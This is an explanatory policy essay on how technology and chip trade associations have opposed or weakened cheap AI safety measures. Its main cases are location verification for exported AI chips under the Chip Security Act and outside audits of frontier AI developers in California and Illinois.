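# How trade associations block low-cost AI safety rules

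## What counts as a cheap safety measure, and what counts as blocking it

Trade associations represent the firms in one industry. They answer government consultations, send witnesses to hearings, propose amendments and meet officials. In most democracies, they take part in making nearly every rule that would bind their members. Now that lawmakers have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence, technology and semiconductor associations regularly take part in that process too.

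Many proposed AI safety rules are fairly modest administrative requirements, such as reporting a serious accident to a public office, having an outside auditor carry out a check, making an entry in a register, or confirming that an exported chip is in the country named on its licence. In several cases in the United States, the European Union and Australia, officials said that such a measure, or the need behind it, was justified, then dropped, weakened or postponed it after industry bodies objected. In other cases the industry bodies objected and lost. People arguing over a bill use "cheap" and "blocked" in more than one sense, so comparing these cases requires some care with both words.

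### What a measure costs, and whom

A control option is a requirement, such as an incident report or an audit, that a regulator could adopt to reduce a risk. (The term is unrelated to "AI control", a research programme on keeping models in check even if they work against their developers.) A control option can cost a firm money in two ways, and the two amounts may differ greatly.

Compliance cost is what the firm spends to carry out the requirement, such as staff time, software and an auditor's fee. Officials can estimate it roughly from how many people would do the work and for how long. Commercial cost is what the firm expects to lose because the requirement works or because outsiders can see its results. News of a dangerous fault may put customers off. An audit may give a court a record of what the firm knew and when. A location check on chips may end sales to buyers who were secretly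 passing them on. Estimates of compliance cost leave out these losses, so a requirement that takes only two employees to run may still threaten a product line.

### Example: two measures against one risk (invented figures)

Suppose an AI failure would cause $1 billion of damage, mostly to people who have no dealings with the developer, and a regulator is considering two measures against it.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
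|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost per year | $1 million | $20 million |
| Cut in the yearly chance of the loss | 0.5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected loss avoided per year | $5 million | $10 million |
| Net result per year, before any lost sales | $4 million gain | $10 million loss |

The expected loss avoided is the cut in probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so for A it is 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million a year. A is worth adopting even if the regulator has greatly overestimated its effect, because it would break even if it cut the yearly chance by only 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of what the regulator expects. B protects people better than A does but costs more than the expected loss it avoids, so an association that opposed it on grounds of cost would be right.

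Suppose A would also cost the one firm it affects $50 million a year in sales. If the firm keeps 60 cents of each sales dollar after production costs, it loses $30 million in profit, plus $1 million in compliance costs. It gets almost none of the $5 million benefit, because the damage A prevents would fall on other people. Opposing A is therefore an ordinary business decision. A lobbying campaign that lowered A's chance of becoming law by ten percentage points would be worth up to $3.1 million for each year A would have been in force, about three times the compliance cost.

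The firm also has a reason to complain about paperwork instead of lost sales. If the measure is meant to stop those sales, the public will usually find the complaint about paperwork more persuasive. An official who responds by reducing the paperwork may then find that the opposition continues.

### When lost sales count as a cost to society

But the regulator cannot simply ignore the $50 million. Whether to count it depends on the kind of sale and on what the buyers do next.

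If the buyers move to a rival whose product is as good and costs no more to make, the money goes from one firm to another. Economists call this a transfer, and society as a whole loses little or nothing.

If buyers go without a lawful product they wanted, society loses the difference between what the product was worth to them and what it would have cost to make, not $50 million. Suppose buyers valued it at $60 million and making it would have used $20 million of labour and materials. Society then loses $40 million a year, which turns measure A's net benefit of $4 million into a net loss of $36 million. A firm that can show this has a good argument against A, even though A is cheap to carry out.

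Lost profit from unlawful sales is no reason to leave a ban on exporting a chip to a certain country unchecked, because the government has already decided that those sales should not happen. Whether the ban is a mistake is a separate question from whether firms should obey it. But the same check can also reduce lawful sales, since buyers may dislike a device that reports its location or worry that it will fail. On the figures above, A stays worthwhile only while the lost lawful sales that nobody replaces come to less than $5 million of the $50 million. The seller is usually better placed than the regulator to know that share.

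The other commercial costs also combine transfers with real costs. When a firm compensates people it has harmed, the payment is a transfer, but the lawyers' time is a real cost. A leaked trade secret helps a competitor, which offsets part of the loss, but firms that expect leaks may do less research, and that may leave everyone poorer. An association therefore has a fair point when it objects that an audit could expose trade secrets, but someone has to estimate how large that cost is.

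### Official acceptance and the five forms of blocking

Official acceptance means that the deciding authority has said on the record that the measure, or the need it addresses, is justified. The statement may appear in the explanatory text of a draft regulation, in a minister's reply to a consultation, or in a governor's signing or veto message. A speech by a bill's sponsor is not enough, because sponsors tend to favour their own bills. Accepting the need is weaker than accepting the measure. A governor, for example, may agree that the state should learn quickly of serious accidents but think the bill sets the wrong deadline. If officials accepted neither the need nor the measure, the simplest explanation for the measure's failure is that they saw little merit in it.

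Outright defeat is only one of the ways in which industry can block a measure. There are five:

1. Defeat. The measure loses a vote, dies in committee or meets a veto.
2. Removal of the working part. The law passes without the clause that would have given it effect, such as the outside auditor or the event that triggers a report.
3. Postponement. The duty stays in the law and its starting date moves back.
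4. Override by a higher law. A federal statute, for example, displaces the laws of the states, which American lawyers call preemption.
5. Replacement with a voluntary promise. Firms undertake to do something similar, and no authority can penalise them if they stop.

None of these outcomes is bad in itself. A regulator that dropped measure B after industry objected would have made the right decision, and a delay can be sensible when the technical standards firms need are not ready.

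These methods of weakening rules are older than AI. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call it "corrosive capture" when organised firms make regulation less strict than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. One of their examples is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

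### Who speaks for industry

Three American associations matter most for AI rules. TechNet represents technology companies in Washington and the state capitals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet, computing and communications firms and also works in Brussels. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents chip makers. The US Chamber of Commerce represents business in general. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also lobby in their own names.

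A single firm answers publicly for what it asks, while a trade association can raise an objection that no member would want to sign alone. The association also has to settle on a position its members can accept, though that position may still be the view of a few large funders. In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson cited an estimate that in almost half of American trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly 50 per cent of the cost. It therefore helps to count firms and associations separately, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) does when it sorts 2,664 public comments on federal AI policy by type of commenter.

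A developer coalition is looser than a trade association. Developers, investors or users of AI form one to influence policy, sometimes on a single bill, and it need not offer its members anything else. A super PAC is an American political fund that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It influences legislators by affecting their chances of election.

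### Why a few firms organise better than many people

In the invented example, if measure A protected five million people, each would gain about $1 a year, while one firm would lose $31 million. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why the five million would probably stay silent. Each person gets the benefit whether or not they help to win it, and one person's contribution makes no visible difference, so self-interested people leave the work to others even when they all agree on the goal. A large group overcomes this only by compelling its members to contribute or by offering them some separate reward. An industry with a handful of firms has less of a problem, because each firm's share of the gain may be large enough to justify paying for a lobby. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) adds that voters have too little reason to discover and resist a policy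 that costs each of them a little, because they would have to follow a great many issues that hardly affect them. An industry with much at stake does follow the issue, and it can offer a political party votes and money.

Stigler is best known for the claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", but his article also covers resistance to rules that firms don't want. He argued that when the people who would pay for a regulation are few and can act together, they can weaken, delay or prevent it. He tested the idea on occupational licensing, which tends to raise the price of a service. Veterinarians, unlike barbers or lawyers, had a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Stigler conceded that his statistics on licensing were not robust.

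Later evidence on the theory is mixed. Drope and Hansen, in *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, found that more concentrated American industries are more likely to have politically active associations, as Olson would predict. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), in the *American Journal of Political Science*, described the empirical support for Olson's argument as poor for business, where the argument ought to work best. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The theory also doesn't predict whether an industry will support or oppose a rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that large technology firms will shape new AI rules to entrench themselves, which is a reason to expect them to welcome some rules.

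Olson wrote that particular industries have disproportionate power over questions especially important to them, but that business as a whole does not, because on broad national questions it faces organised labour and other large groups. Business had failed, for instance, to stop progressive taxation. By that reasoning, an association should be strongest on a technical clause that few outsiders read, and weaker once the clause becomes a public dispute.

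### What it takes to show that industry caused the result

None of this proves that industry decided any particular case. The suspicion that it did is usually called regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article. Carpenter and Moss reserve "capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation from the public interest to its own, either in the wording of the law or in how officials apply it. They say that anyone claiming capture must give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

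An industry's benefiting from a rule is not enough to prove capture. The benefit could be a coincidence, a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Carpenter adds in his own chapter of the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, that officials may have represented the firms among their constituents, or that the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing. Tran and colleagues apply the point to AI and note that large computational studies of public comments find at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

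New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture exceptionally demanding and notes that its authors admit probably no case meets it without controversy. The definition also fits legislatures less well than agencies. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to count as capture, since voters can judge it. Several of the disputed AI measures were bills.

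A claim that an association blocked one measure is narrower and does not require a full theory of the public interest, but it still needs evidence on three matters. The first is what the text contained before the association objected, what the association asked for, and what the text contained afterwards. The second is whether something else explains the change just as well, such as a tight budget, a legal doubt, a new government, objections from universities or small firms, or a defect in the draft. The third is what the officials said about their reasons, which deserves weight but not complete trust, because officials who have given way to pressure seldom say so. The evidence is strongest when an accepted clause changes soon after an association asks for that change, the new wording is close to the association's, and the official responsible cites the objection. An outcome that suits industry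 does not by itself establish the cause.

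## Checking where exported AI chips are: the Chip Security Act

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, and bars exports of the most powerful ones to China. The controls are meant to keep the computing power behind the most capable AI systems from governments and companies that might use it dangerously. Firms must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, for a licence to send such chips abroad. BIS has no reliable way of knowing where the chips go after they arrive, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

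The Chip Security Act would require exporters of AI chips to carry out location verification, a technical or physical check that an exported chip is where its licence allows it to be. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a matching bill in the House. The semiconductor industry's main association called the idea potentially infeasible. Nvidia, its best-known member and the leading designer of AI chips, had already built a version of it by then.

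In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, describes how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reports by six news outlets that together point to tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate of about 140,000 for the same year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025 and converts chips of different power into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. It estimates that the equivalent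 of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Nvidia disputes that the problem is serious. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. By 2026 the company was saying instead that diversion was insignificant. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a spokesperson who put it at under half of one per cent "in recent court cases" and called it "a drop in the bucket". That figure and Epoch AI's could both be right, because court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, and a small fraction of the chips sold worldwide could still be a large share of what China has.

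### How the time of a reply limits a chip's distance

The method that the bill's supporters favour is called delay-based or "ping-based" verification. It relies on the fact that a signal needs time to travel, and it works in four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of identity, which it can produce only with a secret key stored inside it.
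3. The server checks the proof, so that another computer nearby cannot answer on the chip's behalf, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal travels out and back, so the chip's maximum distance from the server in kilometres is half the round-trip time in milliseconds multiplied by 200. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 2.5 × 200 = 500 km of the server. It may be much closer, because internet traffic seldom takes the straightest route and network equipment adds delay, but it cannot be further away unless the signal used a faster medium than fibre.

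IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* uses real measurements to work through two cases in which a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest server is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka one way. This puts the chip within 933 km of the server and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 km. China is well within that distance, so an investigator would have a reason to look further.

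A fast reply is therefore strong evidence of where a chip is, while a slow reply leaves its location uncertain. Replies are often slow for innocent reasons. The average round trip for messages between Seoul and Shanghai is about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply that takes 356 milliseconds could come from up to 35,600 km away, further than any two places on Earth are from each other. The servers therefore need to be close to the customers and have good connections. IAPS thinks a few servers each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the restricted countries. In East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe, each server might cover only one large city or subregion. The total comes to several dozen servers at most.

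A cautious regulator could base the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case smugglers have a connection faster than fibre. The 5-millisecond reply would then give a limit of 750 km instead of 500. This would cause more false alarms. From some trials with real reply times, IAPS guesses that this check might fail to clear chips that are where they should be in more than half of cases, though better calibration could reduce that. IAPS also accepts that a determined and well-equipped government could deceive the system, and recommends it as a deterrent that makes smuggling harder and more expensive.

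### Inspections, sworn statements and signals

The version of the bill that went through the House Foreign Affairs Committee lets BIS choose among security mechanisms and does not require the signal method. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. These differ greatly in cost and in how much they prove. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares inspections, video checks and signals; the first row of the table adds the sworn statement.

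| Method | Cost | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement by the company | Very low | Someone has accepted legal responsibility for a stated location | A smuggler can sign one |
| On-site inspection | High, mostly labour | The chips were there on the day of the visit | Too expensive as a routine |
| Video walkthrough | Lower than a visit | The site looked right on camera | The operator can stage it or fake the video with AI |
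| Timed signal | Low once the servers are running | The chip is within a certain distance now | Little use while chips are in transit or storage |

A sworn statement is the cheapest method for the exporter, but it adds little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China under documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Inspectors are much harder to fool, but BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that the $450 million requested for the agency for 2027 would be enough. She suggests combining the methods, using signals for routine checks and sending inspectors where the signals look wrong.

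A signal check cannot follow a crate from port to port, which matters because diversion typically happens in transit. It can, though, show that a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia has never reported from there, and IAPS lists a failure to report among the things that should prompt an investigation. Some weeks may pass before anyone notices, but at present BIS can learn nothing from a chip's silence.

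### What the check would cost

IAPS estimates that a signal system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The only calculation it shows is in a footnote, which it calls extremely tentative. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year to house and maintain. With 36 servers, the total would be between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years. Over five years the upper figure rises to about $1.3 million, so the estimate holds only for a modest network and a fairly short period.

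The footnote also covers only the servers. It leaves out writing and testing the software on the chips, guarding the secret keys, and investigating chips that fail the location check. If a large share of chips that had not been smuggled failed the check, investigating them could easily cost more than the servers. Still, the estimate could be far too low without changing the conclusion. CNAS describes one smuggler's order for servers containing 2,400 H100 chips, worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. A system ten times as expensive as IAPS expects would cost as much as 200 of those chips.

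The government's own costs look modest too. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The office also says that private firms' costs would stay below $214 million a year, but supporters of the bill could easily misread this figure. It covers only firms that need no licence and would have to answer the department's requests for information. US budget law does not count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate, so the office did not estimate what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms.

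In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that the signal method was the cheapest option that the bill allows. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports this finding, citing MIT Technology Review, but gives no amounts. MIT Technology Review also judged the signal method the hardest to evade. If both judgements are right, a regulator need not pay more for the stronger check, except at sites where signals do not work.

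These are all compliance costs. The commercial costs, mainly sales that chip makers might lose, could be far larger, and most of the industry's more serious objections are about them.

### Acceptance in Washington, and the associations' case against

Officials had accepted the need for location checks before Congress acted on the bill. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips to make sure they were not in countries of concern, but it did not promise to require anything. BIS had gone further in one licensing programme for data centres abroad. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS made approval depend on whether applicants could show that chips had stayed in the intended country, and it named delay-based verification as one way to do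 so.

In the same month as the Action Plan, seven associations, including TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and asked them to consider other approaches before holding a vote. They said they opposed smuggling, but that nobody had tested location checks across a worldwide network or against people trying to defeat them. They wanted Congress to give the enforcement agencies more money first, and they wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body for technical standards, to study whether location checks were feasible before any requirement became law. They did not say how long the study should take.

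The Semiconductor Industry Association addressed the subject again in early March 2026, in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The association's president, John Neuffer, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He called the mechanisms "complex, costly, and unproven" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips. Like the joint letter, the statement gave no figure for the cost.

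The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The sponsors had benefited from a Justice Department case earlier that month, which charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The committee also voted on a substitute text. The budget office thought this text might allow inspections and sworn statements, among other mechanisms, so Neuffer's complaint about mandatory on-chip mechanisms is weaker against it than against the earlier text.

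### Whether the check was feasible

Foster, a former particle physicist and chip designer, argued from the start that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. Developers had also demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

In the autumn of 2026 Foster added that Nvidia had privately agreed. He told MIT Technology Review that when his side discussed the bill's technical requirements with the company, its representatives readily said they could meet them. According to Infobae, he also said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and has not confirmed his account. Foster sponsors the bill and was describing a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

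Nvidia's own software is better evidence. In December 2025, about three months before the association's statement, the company was demonstrating Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* attributes that description to a company official. This is the same basic method that IAPS proposed. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

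The association's statement could still be true. Nvidia's software was optional, and the company designed it first for its newest generation of chips. A law would also cover older chips and those of other makers, and would have to work even when owners wanted to cheat. By November 2026 Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, few compared with the "tens of millions" of Nvidia processors that it says are in service in approved countries. But it was strange for the association to call the mechanism "potentially infeasible" while its own member was showing it to customers, and Nvidia could hardly have made that objection in its own name.

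The associations wanted large-scale testing before any legal requirement, but until the law requires it, a chip maker has little reason to add a location check that its buyers do not want. A trial on one class of exports would have addressed the associations' doubt more directly than either a study or an immediate rule for every chip.

### Offline data centres, security flaws and lost exports

Some data centres have no internet connection, or only an occasional one, usually to protect sensitive work. A chip there cannot respond to a signal from outside. The associations raised this in their letter, and they were right about the signal method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that operators of these sites could have periodic on-site audits instead. Audits solve the legal problem but add to the total cost. The amount depends on how many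 controlled chips abroad are in offline sites, and neither side has given a number.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a tracking system would itself be a security risk, because attackers could manipulate beacons, GPS parts and features that "call home", and a worldwide record of chip locations could reveal sensitive sites. He adds that honest companies would bear the burden while smugglers found ways around it. Better-informed supporters of tracking also reject some of these designs. IAPS advises against relying on GPS, which researchers have deceived with about $200 of equipment, and expects that the signal method would need no new hardware, because existing chips contain suitable security modules.

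The record of locations, however, would be worth stealing, whether the chip maker or the government kept it. IAPS left open who should run the checks, how to protect the keys and what oversight would prevent misuse. Those are sensible questions for a regulator to settle in a detailed rule, and much the same ones would arise if inspectors compiled a list of sites.

*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation that supports the bill, concedes that people can fool software checks more easily than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that the checks are still an inexpensive deterrent to large-scale smuggling, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once. The largest shipments matter most for training advanced models, so a check that caught mainly those would still be worth having.

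The industry's best argument is that requiring location checks would damage trust in its chips. On 31 July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "serious security issues" in the H20, a chip made for sale in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records the regulator's statement that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied having built in any back door. The suspicion arose when no American law required location checks, but such a law would make the claim about tracking true.

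Supporters reply that the bill requires very little information. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that delay-based methods can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data from it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring anything that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". For this bill, that fully answers the charge about remote shutdown. Foreign buyers may reasonably be less reassured, because Foster has said that next year he will propose operating licences for advanced processors, which each chip would have to verify before it connected. Data centres run for years, so buyers have to consider what Congress might add to a system once it exists.

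If such buyers turned to Chinese suppliers, American officials would see a harm even where an economist saw only a transfer from one seller to another, because the switch would strengthen the industry that the export controls are meant to hold back. But Chinese chips were poor alternatives when the bill appeared. CNAS found that developers had trained only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 on Chinese chips, although Chinese officials strongly encouraged firms to use them. This suggests that most buyers would tolerate a rough location check to get an American chip. The evidence is weaker for later years, when Chinese chips may be better. The associations were best placed to survey their customers about this, but they offered Congress no estimate.

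The bill's supporters also have interests. GeoComply sells location technology and could gain from the law. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, its paper with ASF, presents the signal method as practical and probably the main way of complying.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

Export measures often reach a vote as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House and Senate each write a version and then negotiate a common text in private. At that stage, negotiators can quietly drop a measure that has survived committee.

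This happened in 2025 to the GAIN AI Act, a bill sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it from the defence bill and had the White House's support. Huang called the measure "detrimental" to the United States. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The GAIN AI Act would have directly restricted lawful sales, so Nvidia had a clearer commercial reason to oppose it than to oppose a location check.

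A year later, the Chip Security Act was also added to a defence bill. By early November 2026, the Senate's version of the bill included it alongside the AI Overwatch Act, Banks's new attempt to limit chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

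Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was already under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling to China. American intelligence reportedly suspected the executive of spying for China. Beijing denies the espionage claim, and Megaspeed says that it complies with export law and will cooperate with investigators. El Español, citing Reuters, reports that the executive allegedly helped send at least $7.5 billion worth of chips to Chinese companies. If that figure is roughly right, a working location check could cost a chip maker far more in lost sales than in servers, whether or not the maker knew where its chips were going. Those lost sales would be ones that were already illegal.

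Foster said that the affair increased support for the bill among his colleagues. The Democrats had also just won control of the next Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the chip measures in the final text. Days after the scandal broke, the Commerce Department published a 132-page rule that required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and limited how much computing power Chinese firms could rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes the four Asian countries as a major smuggling hub.

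Huang returned to his post after eleven days. On 30 November, three days before he was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Government auditors could then see which chips those companies had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The requirement went well beyond an optional product and weakened any remaining claim that location checks could not work. But it covered only some customers, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. Legislators could accept a promise like this instead of passing a law.

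On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence package. Eastland's sources said that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the bills had changed little. Industry won one concession, on the Match Act. An earlier draft would have banned makers of chip-making machines from servicing certain equipment in China, but the later version would let them do so with permission.

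The scandal explains less of this than its timing suggests. The committee had voted unanimously more than seven months before the story broke, and the Senate's defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act. The scandal may well have mattered in the last stage, where the GAIN AI Act had failed, because it made quietly removing the Chip Security Act hard to defend. Nvidia also had less business to protect in China than a year earlier. It had stopped selling the H200 there, the most advanced chip its licences allowed, and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The public record does not show how much each factor mattered, or whether Nvidia lobbied against the Chip Security Act at all in the final weeks.

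In early December 2026 the bill was still not law, because Congress had yet to publish and pass the defence package and the president had yet to sign it. Eastland says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia's existing software would probably qualify, since the company describes it as a way to monitor a data centre's chip inventory. The law would reveal diverted chips but not disable them, so its effect would also depend on what BIS did with the information. The department would still have to decide how often chips must report, what happens when one stops reporting, and whether a signed statement could ever satisfy the requirement, and the associations will be able to argue their case again when it does.

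## Independent audits: dropped in California, required in Illinois

In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a frontier developer does what its safety plan or the law requires. The associations argued that nobody was yet qualified to carry out these audits, much as they had opposed location checks on chips partly because nobody had tested them on a large scale. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which included such audits. A year later the state's legislators cut the audit clause from SB 53 before passing it. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires an audit every year, although four associations had objected.

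### What an auditor would check

SB 315 applies its audit rule to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks that one incident involving its model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the text that the bill's Senate sponsor filed on 19 May, sets out the audit in these steps:

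1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets the thresholds if that is later, the developer hires an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the full versions of documents that it has published with redactions. To protect its secrets, it may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
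3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before releasing each new model, it will test the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor would look for the test results, compare their dates with the release date, and find out who approved the release. The auditor would not have to decide whether the test was good.

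Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), saying that a company could do everything in its plan, pass the audit and still release something risky. The audit could also encourage vaguer plans, because a vague promise is harder to break. But the framework is public, so outsiders can at least see when a company has promised little.

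### What an audit would cost

The developer pays for the audit, but the argument over these bills went ahead without a sound estimate of what that would cost. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis written while the bill still contained an audit clause, covers only the state's own spending. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff who would have had many duties besides audits. The letters in which associations told Illinois that audits would be a burden give no figure for developers either.

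Suppose ten specialists work on one audit for a whole year at $500,000 each (both figures are invented). The audit would cost $5 million, which is 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers and 0.1 per cent for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said that companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the audit would add 2.5 per cent. A real audit could cost more, because few people have the necessary skills and the company's own staff would have to spend time answering questions. But it would have to cost several times more to be a serious expense for most of the companies covered.

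The commercial cost may worry them more. A signed report of material deviations would help the attorney general fine a company for breaking its own framework. SB 315 gives private citizens no new right to sue, but someone suing under another law might cite the published report. The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the invented example, a company that skipped its first audit would save money even after paying the maximum fine, so the law relies partly on companies not wanting to be seen breaking it.

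### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047 would have required much more than an audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training a large model and keep the ability to shut it down. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee developers and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

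San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by Google, Amazon and Meta, all opposed it, as did some investors. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI strongly opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, also opposed it, arguing in Fortune (2024) that it was well-meaning but would harm American innovation.

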